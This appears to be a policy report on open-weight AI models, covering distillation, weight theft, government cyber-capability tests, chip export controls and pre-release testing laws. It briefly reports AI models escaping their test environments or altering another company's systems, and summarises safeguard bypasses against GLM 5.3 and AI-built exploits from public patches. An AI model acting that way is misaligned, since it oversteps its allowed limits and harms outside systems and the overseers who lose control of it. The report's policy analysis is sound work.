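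According to a White House memo of 23 April 2026, models built by covert distillation look comparable to the originals on selected benchmarks but don't match their full performance. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled*, an analysis by security testers, argues that this is no longer consistently true. The testers gave GLM 5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6, the model it was allegedly distilled from, ten hacking scenarios based on flaws they had found themselves, including one that let them take over accounts at a major American bank. They had built this evaluation for internal use, so GLM 5.1's developers couldn't easily have trained for it. GLM 5.1 did better overall, so if it did learn from Opus, it also learned from something else.

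Weaknesses can also come from distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this may explain K3's poor results in writing exploits. That would make sense if K3's developers had relied on models whose filters block most hacking requests, because those models' answers would contain few exploits to learn from. Developers can get round this by letting a model practise, which doesn't require another model's answers. Z.ai, which has developed the GLM series since 2021, trained GLM 5.3 on hacking tasks in controlled environments, where a program can check whether an attack worked. *GLM-5.3*, an article in the AI newsletter Interconnects, argues that the simplest explanation of the model's results is that Z.ai is very good at its work.

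In February, Anthropic said it had built classifiers to detect distillation traffic, was sharing information with other AI companies and cloud providers, and had tightened checks on the kinds of account that fraudsters used most, such as those for students and startups. It said it was also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful as training material without making them worse for customers. These measures might slow a company that depends on copying, but they would do little against one that has learned to train by practice.

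### Theft of weights

A thief who takes a model's weights gets the whole model and can run it without the provider's filters or records. Meta lost control of the weights of its first Llama model in 2023. It had given them only to approved researchers, but someone posted them publicly within about a week of the announcement. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but others stayed online. Vetted customers of Mythos or GPT-6 Cyber, by contrast, never receive the weights.

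Large files are slow to move secretly, which gives a company a chance to notice a theft. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had begun limiting the rate at which data could leave the systems that hold its weights. The effect is easy to calculate:

time to copy = size of the weights ÷ rate at which data can leave

Closed developers don't publish the size of their models, but Kimi K3 in compressed form takes up 1,400 GB. A thief could copy that much in about four hours at 100 megabytes per second, or in 16 days at one megabyte per second. An employee who carried a disk out of the building would avoid any limit on network speed.

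A stolen model might not spread, because an intelligence service that took it would have good reasons to keep it secret, both to hide the theft and to deny the model to its enemies. Theft could give one government a frontier model long before the public has anything similar, and estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones would not reflect that head start.

### The government tests of Kimi K3

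*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is the most careful public comparison of open and closed models' hacking abilities. The British and American testing institutes published it on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 and before it was due to release the weights.

One of their tests was ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University. It measures how well a model can write working exploits for 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Models get credit for intermediate stages, such as crashing the program or gaining the ability to read and change its memory. At the last stage, the attacker can run any code on the target. K3 scored 32%, while GLM 5.2, previously the best open model, scored 24%. K3 didn't reach the last stage on any of the flaws, while the best closed models reached it on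 an average of 20.

The institutes also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM 5.2 to step 11, and the best American models to step 28.5.

K3 completed all the steps in only one of ten attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If the rate is 10%, an attacker who could restart freely would need 22 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90). On a real network, defenders might notice the earlier failures. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a path for the attacker to find.

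The tests had other limits. Because of the way K3 was hosted, the institutes ran only a few of their usual evaluations, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability is based on ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full capabilities. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that customers don't get the models in that form. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A criminal might therefore get more help from K3 than from the public version of Fable, although Fable is the more capable model.

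### Open models after K3

Other open models soon narrowed the gap in writing exploits. On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM 5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company considered the model risky enough to hold back its weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Selected security partners had access during that time. Anthropic made a similar arrangement for Mythos, but it lasted much longer. According to Z.ai's figures, GLM 5.3 is better than Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws but scores below both on ExploitBench.

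The two weeks did not produce strong safeguards. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past them in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude with its safeguards on. The paper also found that GLM 5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits without human help. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the US government's testers had reached a similar view of GLM 5.3's ability twelve days earlier, calling it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the security firm Irregular found that GLM 5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, though still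 behind the leading models.

In October Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing its weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Even so, Moonshot's early benchmark results suggested that the model might be better than GLM 5.3 at some hacking tasks.

### How long is the lag?

Researchers usually measure the lag by taking an open model's score on some test and finding out when a closed model first scored as high:

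lag = release date of the open model − release date of the first closed model to match its score

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* applies this to two kinds of hacking test: a set of 70 separate tasks, and simulated attacks on whole networks. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into an index for general ability, described in its *Open-weight models*, and another for hacking, which Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses to place GLM 5.3. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) uses a general index from another firm, Artificial Analysis. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* describes a measure based on the length of the hacking tasks that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a human expert would need.

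| Estimate | What it compares | Open model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | General ability | GLM 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Epoch AI | General ability | The best open models since January 2026 | 4 on average |
| AISI | Separate hacking tasks | GLM 5.2 | 4 |
| *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* | Length of hacking tasks | GLM 5 | 5.7 |
| Barry | Several hacking tests combined | GLM 5.3 | 6 to 7 |
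| AISI | Attacks on simulated networks | GLM 5.2 | Just under 7 |

Part of the spread comes from testing different skills. GLM 5.2 did as well as a February 2026 model on AISI's separate tasks, but only as well as a November 2025 model on its networks, which required it to carry out a long plan. AISI trusts the network result less because it has fewer networks than tasks. AISI found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in hacking seems to have narrowed since then.

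The amount of computing that testers allow also affects the measured lag. In the work on task length, GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks of about 3.1 hours. When the researchers re-ran its failures with a budget of 10 million tokens, that rose to 10.5 hours. Task length had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, so the gain from the larger budget equaled about ten months of progress (log₂(10.5 ÷ 3.1) × 5.7 ≈ 10). A comparison that gave one model a much larger budget than the other could easily create or hide the whole lag.

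All these figures cover only abilities that open models have already matched, which tends to make the lag look shorter. *How far behind are open models?*, for example, takes a series of scores on each benchmark and records the months between the first closed model to reach each score and the first open one. If a closed model reached 60% in January and an open one in May, the lag is four months. But if a closed model reached 80% in February and no open model has yet, the calculation leaves that score out, however long the wait has been. yaroslavvb similarly notes that GLM 5.2 scored 51, like a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but Fable 5 had already reached 60.

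The estimated lag also depends on which closed models count. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and GLM 5.3, an open model with a similar ability to build exploits, appeared about four months later, in August. Barry's index puts GLM 5.3 level with closed models from January or February, before Mythos, which makes the lag six or seven months. Both estimates can be right, because the index covers more than exploit-building. All these estimates start from release dates, so they leave out the time when only the developer can use a finished model.

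### What a few months are worth

As an illustration of what a lead is worth, suppose that defenders with early access to a closed model fix half of the remaining flaws every four months. The share still open when everyone gets the ability is then:

share still open = (1/2)^(lead in months ÷ 4)

If defenders fix half of the remaining flaws every four months, a four-month lead leaves 50% of the flaws open, an eight-month lead leaves 25%, and a twelve-month lead leaves 12.5%, so each extension helps less than the one before. The result depends heavily on the speed of repair. If defenders took a year to fix half, 79% of the flaws would still be open after four months and 63% after eight.

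Real organisations differ by at least that much. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, one release of Firefox fixed 271 flaws that the company had found with an early version of Mythos Preview. Firefox updates itself on most people's computers, but a hospital whose scanner runs on old software may have to wait for the manufacturer to update it, and benefits much less from the same four months.

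Leaks shorten the lead over whoever gains access through them. If a spy agency uses a stolen account to get into a restricted model one month after launch, it can still exploit 84% of the flaws, even if the public has to wait eight months for access.

Attackers can also learn about a security flaw from its published fix. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested this on Firefox, whose programmers publish their changes before users receive them. The researchers gave GLM 5.3 the published fixes and up to 48 hours to work out what was wrong with the version users still had. For all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, the model built a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, after more than $100,000 of preparation and testing.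 No provider's safeguards interrupted the work.

The fixes alone weren't always enough to build an attack. The attacks on the most recent versions also used a separate, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since repaired. Similar attempts on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. Still, a fix can make users less safe for a few days or weeks, and for longer if their organisation is slow to install updates. The formula above counts a flaw as closed when somebody fixes it, but it should do so only once users have the fix.

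### Marginal risk, and harms nobody can patch

The marginal risk of releasing an open model depends on when it is released as well as what it can do. When Z.ai published GLM 5.3, attackers could already download K3 and GLM 5.2, so the release added what GLM 5.3 could do beyond those models, mainly building complete exploits. Fasano and colleagues judged that difference significant, but noted that defenders could use the model too. A second open model of the same ability would add very little. A release can also add to the risk by making the same attack cheaper to repeat. AISI estimated that a full attempt on its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $46 with GLM 5.2.

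A few months of delay helps much less in biology, where defences can take years to put in place. If vaccines, better air filtration and other defences halved the world's vulnerability every three years, then by the same formula 93% of it would remain after a four-month lead and 86% after an eight-month lead. The closest thing to a patch may be screening by companies that make DNA to order, which can check whether a customer has requested part of a dangerous virus. Governments could use a delay to make that screening compulsory, if they were ready to act.

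Open models show little sign of staying far behind in biology. The safety non-profit SaferAI found GLM 5.2 only a few months behind leading American models on biology tasks, and the model refused none of the sensitive ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI also found that GLM 5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with.

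There is little evidence on whether such answers help anyone make a weapon. In a trial run by the research group Active Site in mid-2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks similar to those needed to make a virus. Those who could use AI models were no more likely to complete the core tasks than those who had only the internet. This suggests that AI models added little risk from beginners at the time, because much of the difficulty lay in the manual work. The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and the result may not apply to trained biologists, who already have the manual skills and might lack only the knowledge.

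## Can controls on chips and cloud computing limit open models before release?

Officials can't recall a model's published weights, but they may be able to stop a company from training the model. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, argued in September 2026 that export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints". He was writing about export controls in general. For AI models, the most obvious chokepoint is the supply of chips.

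Chips are physical goods, so they can't be downloaded the way open models can. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train frontier models, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and TSMC depends on machines that only ASML in the Netherlands makes. According to the American Action Forum, the United States has worked with the Netherlands and Japan since 2022 to keep chipmaking equipment from China as well.

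In a July statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei argues that China can't build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, because it makes too few of its own. If he is right, limiting the supply of American chips would hamper Moonshot or DeepSeek, even though Washington can't give either company orders.

Chip controls affect both open and closed models, but they could also encourage open release. A Chinese company with too few chips to serve foreign customers can publish its weights and let hosts abroad run the model on their own machines. Companies also have other commercial motives for open release. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares China's free models to Huawei's telecoms strategy, in which the profit comes from selling related products.

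### How many chips a model needs

A common rule of thumb for the computing needed to train a language model is:

training operations = 6 × parameters used per token × tokens of training text

An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If developers get 40% of that speed in practice, one chip does about 3 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days. The table shows how many of these chips each of three training runs would need to finish in 90 days, calculated by dividing the run's total operations by that figure.

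| Training run | Operations | H100s needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| A small model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens | 7 × 10²³ | 230 |
| Kimi K2, which uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token | 3 × 10²⁴ | 960 |
| A run at the threshold in the AI Diffusion Rule | 10²⁶ | 32,000 |

These figures cover only the main training run, and developers also need chips for experiments, later training and serving customers. A company would struggle to hide the purchase of 32,000 advanced chips, but a few hundred would fit in one corner of an ordinary data centre. Chip controls might therefore limit the largest open models while barely affecting small ones.

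Thresholds based on computing have the same gap. EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and Gomes points out that models people can run on their own computers may fall below that level. Kimi K2 would also fall below it by the rule of thumb, and removing a model's refusals takes far less computing than the threshold.

### What US rules allow in December 2026

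Companies need a licence to send advanced AI chips to China. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider some applications case by case instead of normally refusing them. According to the Compute Law Blog, the change covers chips shipped directly from the United States that score below 21,000 for processing performance and can move less than 6,500 gigabytes per second to and from memory. The performance score is:

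score = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

Nvidia's H200 qualifies because it does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of about 15,800, and moves 4,800 gigabytes per second. The B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, scores about 36,000 and doesn't qualify.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warns that H200 sales increase China's supply of high-end chips and make the rules harder to enforce. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s under licence but still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found in April that China was lawfully buying large volumes of advanced AI chips, so some of the computing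 power behind Chinese open models is legally obtained.

Congress may soon tighten the rules. On 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
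- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment by ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls. Companies would need US permission to service restricted machines in China.

The servicing rule could matter because China is trying to build its own chipmaking equipment. In *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions*, Chiu (2026) writes that China's new lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, aren't ready for production, but that servicing by American and allied companies is speeding up their development.

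### Smuggled chips

Shortly after the agreement on the defence bill, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared before the Senate Banking Committee. He admitted that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026).

Nobody knows exactly how many AI chips are smuggled into China. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If one company had all 140,000 and they were all H100s, it could run four training runs of 10²⁶ operations each at once. But smugglers sell to many buyers, and chips in small clusters are of little use for training a frontier model.

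Prosecutors have caught only part of this trade. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s in about eight months, using false shipping papers. That is about 5,000 chips at roughly $30,000 each. The US Justice Department had broken up the network by December 2025. The Commerce Department had few people to look for the rest, with one export control officer in 2025 for all of Southeast Asia and Australia, although much of the suspected smuggling ran through Singapore and Malaysia.

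Senators also asked Huang about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips and is suspected of diverting some to China. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) says Nvidia did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips and is still investigating. He concedes that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

Three days before the hearing, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to install its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud providers there must join the monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. This requirement gives providers a commercial reason to cooperate, but a smuggler posing as an ordinary buyer has no partner status to lose.

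One way to check a chip's location is to send it a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is less than 300 kilometres from the server that sent the message. The chip can sign its reply with a secret key so that another machine can't answer for it. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles at best, and Nvidia has given no start date. That accuracy is enough to show that a chip has moved from Malaysia to China, but a location check doesn't reveal who is using a chip that stayed in Malaysia.

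### Rented chips and customer checks

A Chinese developer that can rent chips in another country doesn't need to smuggle them, and US rules allowed such rentals for years. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a briefing by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says the rented computing China reportedly uses could raise the country's total computing power by at least 60% in 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology calls the cloud "a path of least resistance" for companies that can't buy the chips.

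The remote-access rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this route by requiring licences for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. It also covers companies whose ultimate parent is in China, and companies from other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster notes that exporters now also need licences to send such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is ultimately an American company. Nvidia plans to apply the remote-access rule worldwide, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

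The Commerce Department's export control bureau has to enforce a rule that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote, according to the bureau's own announcement (BIS, 2026). *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen that happen before.

To follow the rule, a cloud company has to know who its customers are and who owns them. Banks do similar checks to prevent money laundering. The Institute for Security and Technology believes the Remote Access Security Act would also require more of these checks. A Chinese developer could still rent computing power through a front company in Singapore, or split its work among several providers so that none supplies a "significant" amount.

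Governments could ask cloud companies to report some customers as well as refuse others. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. A year later President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposed reporting requirement. A cloud company could produce a basic report without reading customers' data, since it knows how many chips each rented and for how long. But it couldn't tell from those numbers whether a customer was training a model to design drugs or to break into networks, or whether the customer planned to publish the weights.

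Controlling who runs a finished open model is harder. A government could tell cloud companies not to run a named model, and the companies could check for it by comparing customers' files with the published weights. But changing a single weight would defeat an exact comparison, and many customers rent a bare machine and encrypt their files. Gomes would rather build the checks into the chips, which could record large training runs and limit computing for unapproved runs. This could work even in a private data centre, but not on chips that people already own.

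### Did the controls slow Chinese open models?

The United States began restricting AI chip sales to China in October 2022, and most of the strongest open models are now Chinese. But China's early successes are weak evidence of how well the controls work. According to CSIS (2025), a Washington think tank, DeepSeek reportedly trained a leading open model of May 2024 on Nvidia A100 chips it had stockpiled before the first rules took effect. It trained R1, released in January 2025, on H800s, which were legal to export until October 2023. Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 are a better test because they appeared in the summer of 2026.

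A rough calculation suggests how far behind Chinese developers would be if computing power were all that mattered. Gomes cites 2025 figures from Epoch AI that give the United States about 75% of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters and China about 15%, a fivefold difference. If better training methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every eight months, as estimated earlier, then:

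delay in months = 8 × log₂(how many times less computing)

A fivefold shortage of computing works out to a delay of about 19 months, but most estimates put the best open models only four to seven months behind. The calculation's crude assumptions explain only part of the difference. They leave out that several American companies share their country's computing and use much of it to serve customers, and that it is easier to follow a method already shown to work.

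Amodei emphasises distillation, which takes much less computing than training from scratch and which he thinks can bring Chinese models within a few months of American ones. He also blames smuggling. Chatham House puts more weight on efficiency, arguing that developers increasingly improve models through better algorithms and designs instead of more computing. Developers could also use Chinese chips, but David Feith of the Hudson Institute argues that these are falling further behind American ones, partly because of the controls. A company can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, but this takes more electricity and engineering.

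These explanations can all be partly true. If developers depend on rented chips, the November rule could slow them noticeably. By the formula above, losing a source that had raised China's computing power by 60% would set them back about five months, unless they found replacements. Closing the loopholes would achieve less if developers depend mainly on efficient methods. The table shows what evidence would support each explanation.

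| Main explanation | What we would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Smuggled or rented American chips | Cloud or court records of large training runs, and slower progress once enforcement tightens |
| Distillation | Slower progress after closed developers block suspicious accounts |
| Efficient training | Other researchers can match the results with the stated amount of computing and no answers from closed models |
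| Chinese chips | Factories produce enough chips, and developers' training records show that they used them |

This evidence doesn't settle whether the controls have worked. They may have slowed Chinese developers even as the gap narrowed, since the best open models might otherwise have caught up completely. According to Just Security, export controls may buy time but can no longer determine who leads in AI. That time would still help defenders fix software flaws.

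The November rule could provide a natural experiment, especially if Chinese developers that relied on rented chips slow down more than those that didn't. The defence bill could make the result harder to interpret by cutting off other supplies at about the same time. Models released in early 2027 may also have finished training before the rule came into force, so its effects may not be visible until later that year.

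## Should pre-release testing cover open models as well as closed ones?

Even if a government can't stop a company from training a model, it may be able to make the company wait before publishing the weights. Until the weights are published, officials know who has the model and can ask for changes. A danger discovered after release is much harder to deal with if people already have copies.

Meta made a late discovery of this kind in 2026. An outside testing company's configuration mistake let Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 onto the internet during a cybersecurity test, and the model altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, almost four weeks after it began selling access to the model. It could still have changed or withdrawn the model then. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that plan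 should excuse the company from the same testing.

Some open developers leave a short period for outsiders to test a model before its weights are public. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July. British and American government testers released their results between those dates, so governments can test a foreign open model before its weights are published. But no American official could have ordered Moonshot to delay publication if the results had been alarming.

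### What the United States asks of developers

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, led to the current system of voluntary reviews. The White House completed a framework for the reviews in early August but did not publish it. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI …* (Conner, 2026) listed basic uncertainties that remained, including which models the framework covers and who has access to it.

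Most of what outsiders know about the government's pre-release reviews comes from leaks. A company can submit a closed model before release, and the government reviews it under security terms that both sides have agreed. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the reviews focus on the cybersecurity risks of the most advanced American models. It cites three people familiar with the policy who said that it does not apply to open models, an exemption the industry had lobbied for. Axios reports that the framework also may not be read as restricting open models after their release. That clause alone would still allow a review before release, when a review would be most useful.

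Chinese developers were never likely to join the framework, because it depends on companies wanting good relations with the US government. Joseph Hoefer of the public affairs firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". The exemption therefore matters most for American developers of open models, such as Meta and the startup Reflection AI, which officials could easily have asked to take part.

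Developers of closed models have less choice than the word "voluntary" suggests, because the Commerce Department has already shown with Anthropic that it can take a model off the market. The White House has also begun to ask for more than government reviews. Its SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

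OpenAI has proposed a federal law that would rely on evaluations of severe risks and third-party audits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the necessary methods do not yet exist. The lack of methods is a bigger problem for open models, because an auditor also has to estimate what the model could do after strangers modify it.

### The bills before Congress

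Three serious proposals in Congress would make reviews compulsory. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a draft of the SAFE AI Act in early December, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, first introduced in July. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

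| | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates | Independent organisations | Government staff working inside the companies | Independent organisations |
| What officials decide | Whether to block a dangerous model; there are no binding federal safety standards | Whether a model meets government safety standards, and whether to block it | Whether to approve each advanced model before release |
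| Support | Trahan; the July version had three sponsors from each party | Two Democrats and one Republican | Schiff, a Democrat |

How officials can block a release matters more for an open model than for a closed one. Under a licensing system like MONITOR's, a developer has to wait until officials approve the release. If officials instead rely on emergency orders, they have to notice the danger and act before the developer uploads the files. An order issued even a day later could still withdraw a closed model, but not an open one that people have already downloaded.

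The July version of FRONTIER included such orders. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a developer could ask for a fast hearing at which the Commerce Secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could then go to court. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day. The July bill also made this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so the Commerce Department could not have sent another letter like the one to Anthropic on those grounds.

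SAFE would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of its other measures, including routine tests, would start only after 18 months. That is more than twice most estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones, so models as capable as today's best closed ones would probably be free to download before the routine tests began.

A law's definitions also determine which open models it covers. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. "Deploying" such a model includes letting others copy or modify it. The text also gives "releasing a model weight" as an example of a change that can require a new risk assessment. A company that had tested a hosted model might therefore have to assess it again before publishing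 it, which makes sense because the hosted service's filters would no longer protect it.

The July bill would have placed many of its duties on "large" developers, those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. Only "very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would have needed assessments by licensed outside organisations. The office of Rep. Obernolte, the bill's Republican co-author, argued in a press release that tying coverage to spending would spare smaller innovators from red tape.

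The revenue test could also exempt some open developers that are not small. Suppose a startup spent $3 billion of investors' money on a model and gave away the weights. If it earned only $40 million from related services, it would fall outside both groups. A company that sold access to the same model would probably earn more and have to follow the rules.

The regulator could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every eight months, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in two years. The law would then gradually stop covering models of the same ability.

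The July text is stricter in one respect than the usual test of marginal risk. When deciding whether a model poses a catastrophic risk, assessors would disregard information that people can already find in a similar form, but only if the source is not a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore could not rely on that exclusion just because Kimi K3 already gives the same dangerous answer. It might still argue that the help is "publicly available", which matters under another part of the definition.

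Senators were also negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe models. Companies could challenge a block in court, and the negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the talks had stalled by late September. Like the Remote Access Security Act, all these bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them by early January.

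### The European rule

The EU's AI Act already applies to open general-purpose models. Its exemption for them is narrower than people often assume, as the table shows.

| Duty of the developer | Ordinary closed model | Ordinary open model | Open or closed model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
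| Follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test the model, including by simulated attack, and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Report serious incidents and secure the model | No | No | Yes |

The exemption saves open developers some paperwork, but they still face every test that a closed model of the same risk level would. The law presumes systemic risk when a developer uses more than 10²⁵ operations in training, a tenth of FRONTIER's threshold. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will, so the Commission may hear about a model before training ends. The developer can argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it poses one.

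Even the exemption for ordinary models depends on the licence. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidance, a licence does not count as open if it limits the number of users or requires some businesses to sign a separate commercial agreement. Meta's Llama licence and Moonshot's Kimi K3 licence probably fail that test.

Developers carry out the required tests themselves and don't need the Commission's approval to publish. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, as the policy newsletter The Framework (2026) notes. The Act's original timetable let the Commission begin fining developers of general-purpose models a year later, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also tell a developer to withdraw or recall a model, though a recall wouldn't reach downloaded copies. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes growing doubts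 by October 2026 about whether European regulators had the resources to enforce the Act.

### Which open models should face a test?

MacCarthy wants all models of similar ability to be tested equally, and Anthropic has asked for the same. In this view, publishing the weights is a business decision that doesn't make a model less dangerous. Kimi K3 reportedly escaped its test environment, though without breaking into anyone else's systems, so open models can misbehave in the same ways as closed ones.

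Critics reply that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless when anyone can remove them. MacCarthy answers that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation. The comparison is weak, because a provider can cut off a customer who abuses its fine-tuning service. A better answer is to test the model without its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Testing the published version still has some value, since most people will use it unmodified and could be harmed if it malfunctions.

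Testing open and closed models equally therefore requires different tests. An examiner should test a hosted model with the filters that customers will face, and an open model after a serious attempt to remove its refusals and add dangerous skills. Two equally capable models could then get different results, which developers of open models would see as discrimination. But both tests would measure how much harm people could do with what the company gives them.

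Under other proposals, developers would release a model in stages. A developer could host the model first, then give the weights to approved laboratories, and publish them only if nothing alarming turned up. The hosted stage would show what people try to do with the model, and the laboratories could study how easily fine-tuning makes it dangerous. Z.ai's two-week delay with GLM 5.3 was a brief version of this. Toh and Jain's three tiers would go further by keeping the most capable systems with vetted organisations indefinitely. Once the laboratories have the weights, though, one dishonest recipient can publish them, as somebody did with the first Llama model.

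Supporters of an exemption think open models need protection from rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Masnick (2026), on the technology site Techdirt, argues that holding open models back would do more damage to the wider AI ecosystem. Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open models do not yet match the most advanced American models, which makes reviewing them seem less urgent. That reason weakens whenever an open model catches up, and reviewers can learn little about an open rival without filters from the earlier review of a closed model.

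A fourth option is to require models to pass a test before they enter the American market. Just Security proposes admitting Chinese models on the same terms as American ones and removing them if later tests find a flaw. China already requires developers to submit models for official screening before offering them to the public there, so Beijing would find it hard to object to testing in principle, although its own screening mainly covers political content.

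### Developers who refuse

Moonshot has no legal duty to give American examiners an early copy of its next model. Equal testing and staged release both depend on the developer's cooperation before publication, so neither would work with a Chinese company that refused. European law gives officials somewhat more leverage because it requires a foreign developer of a systemic-risk model to appoint a representative in the EU, but a company with no European business may not appoint one.

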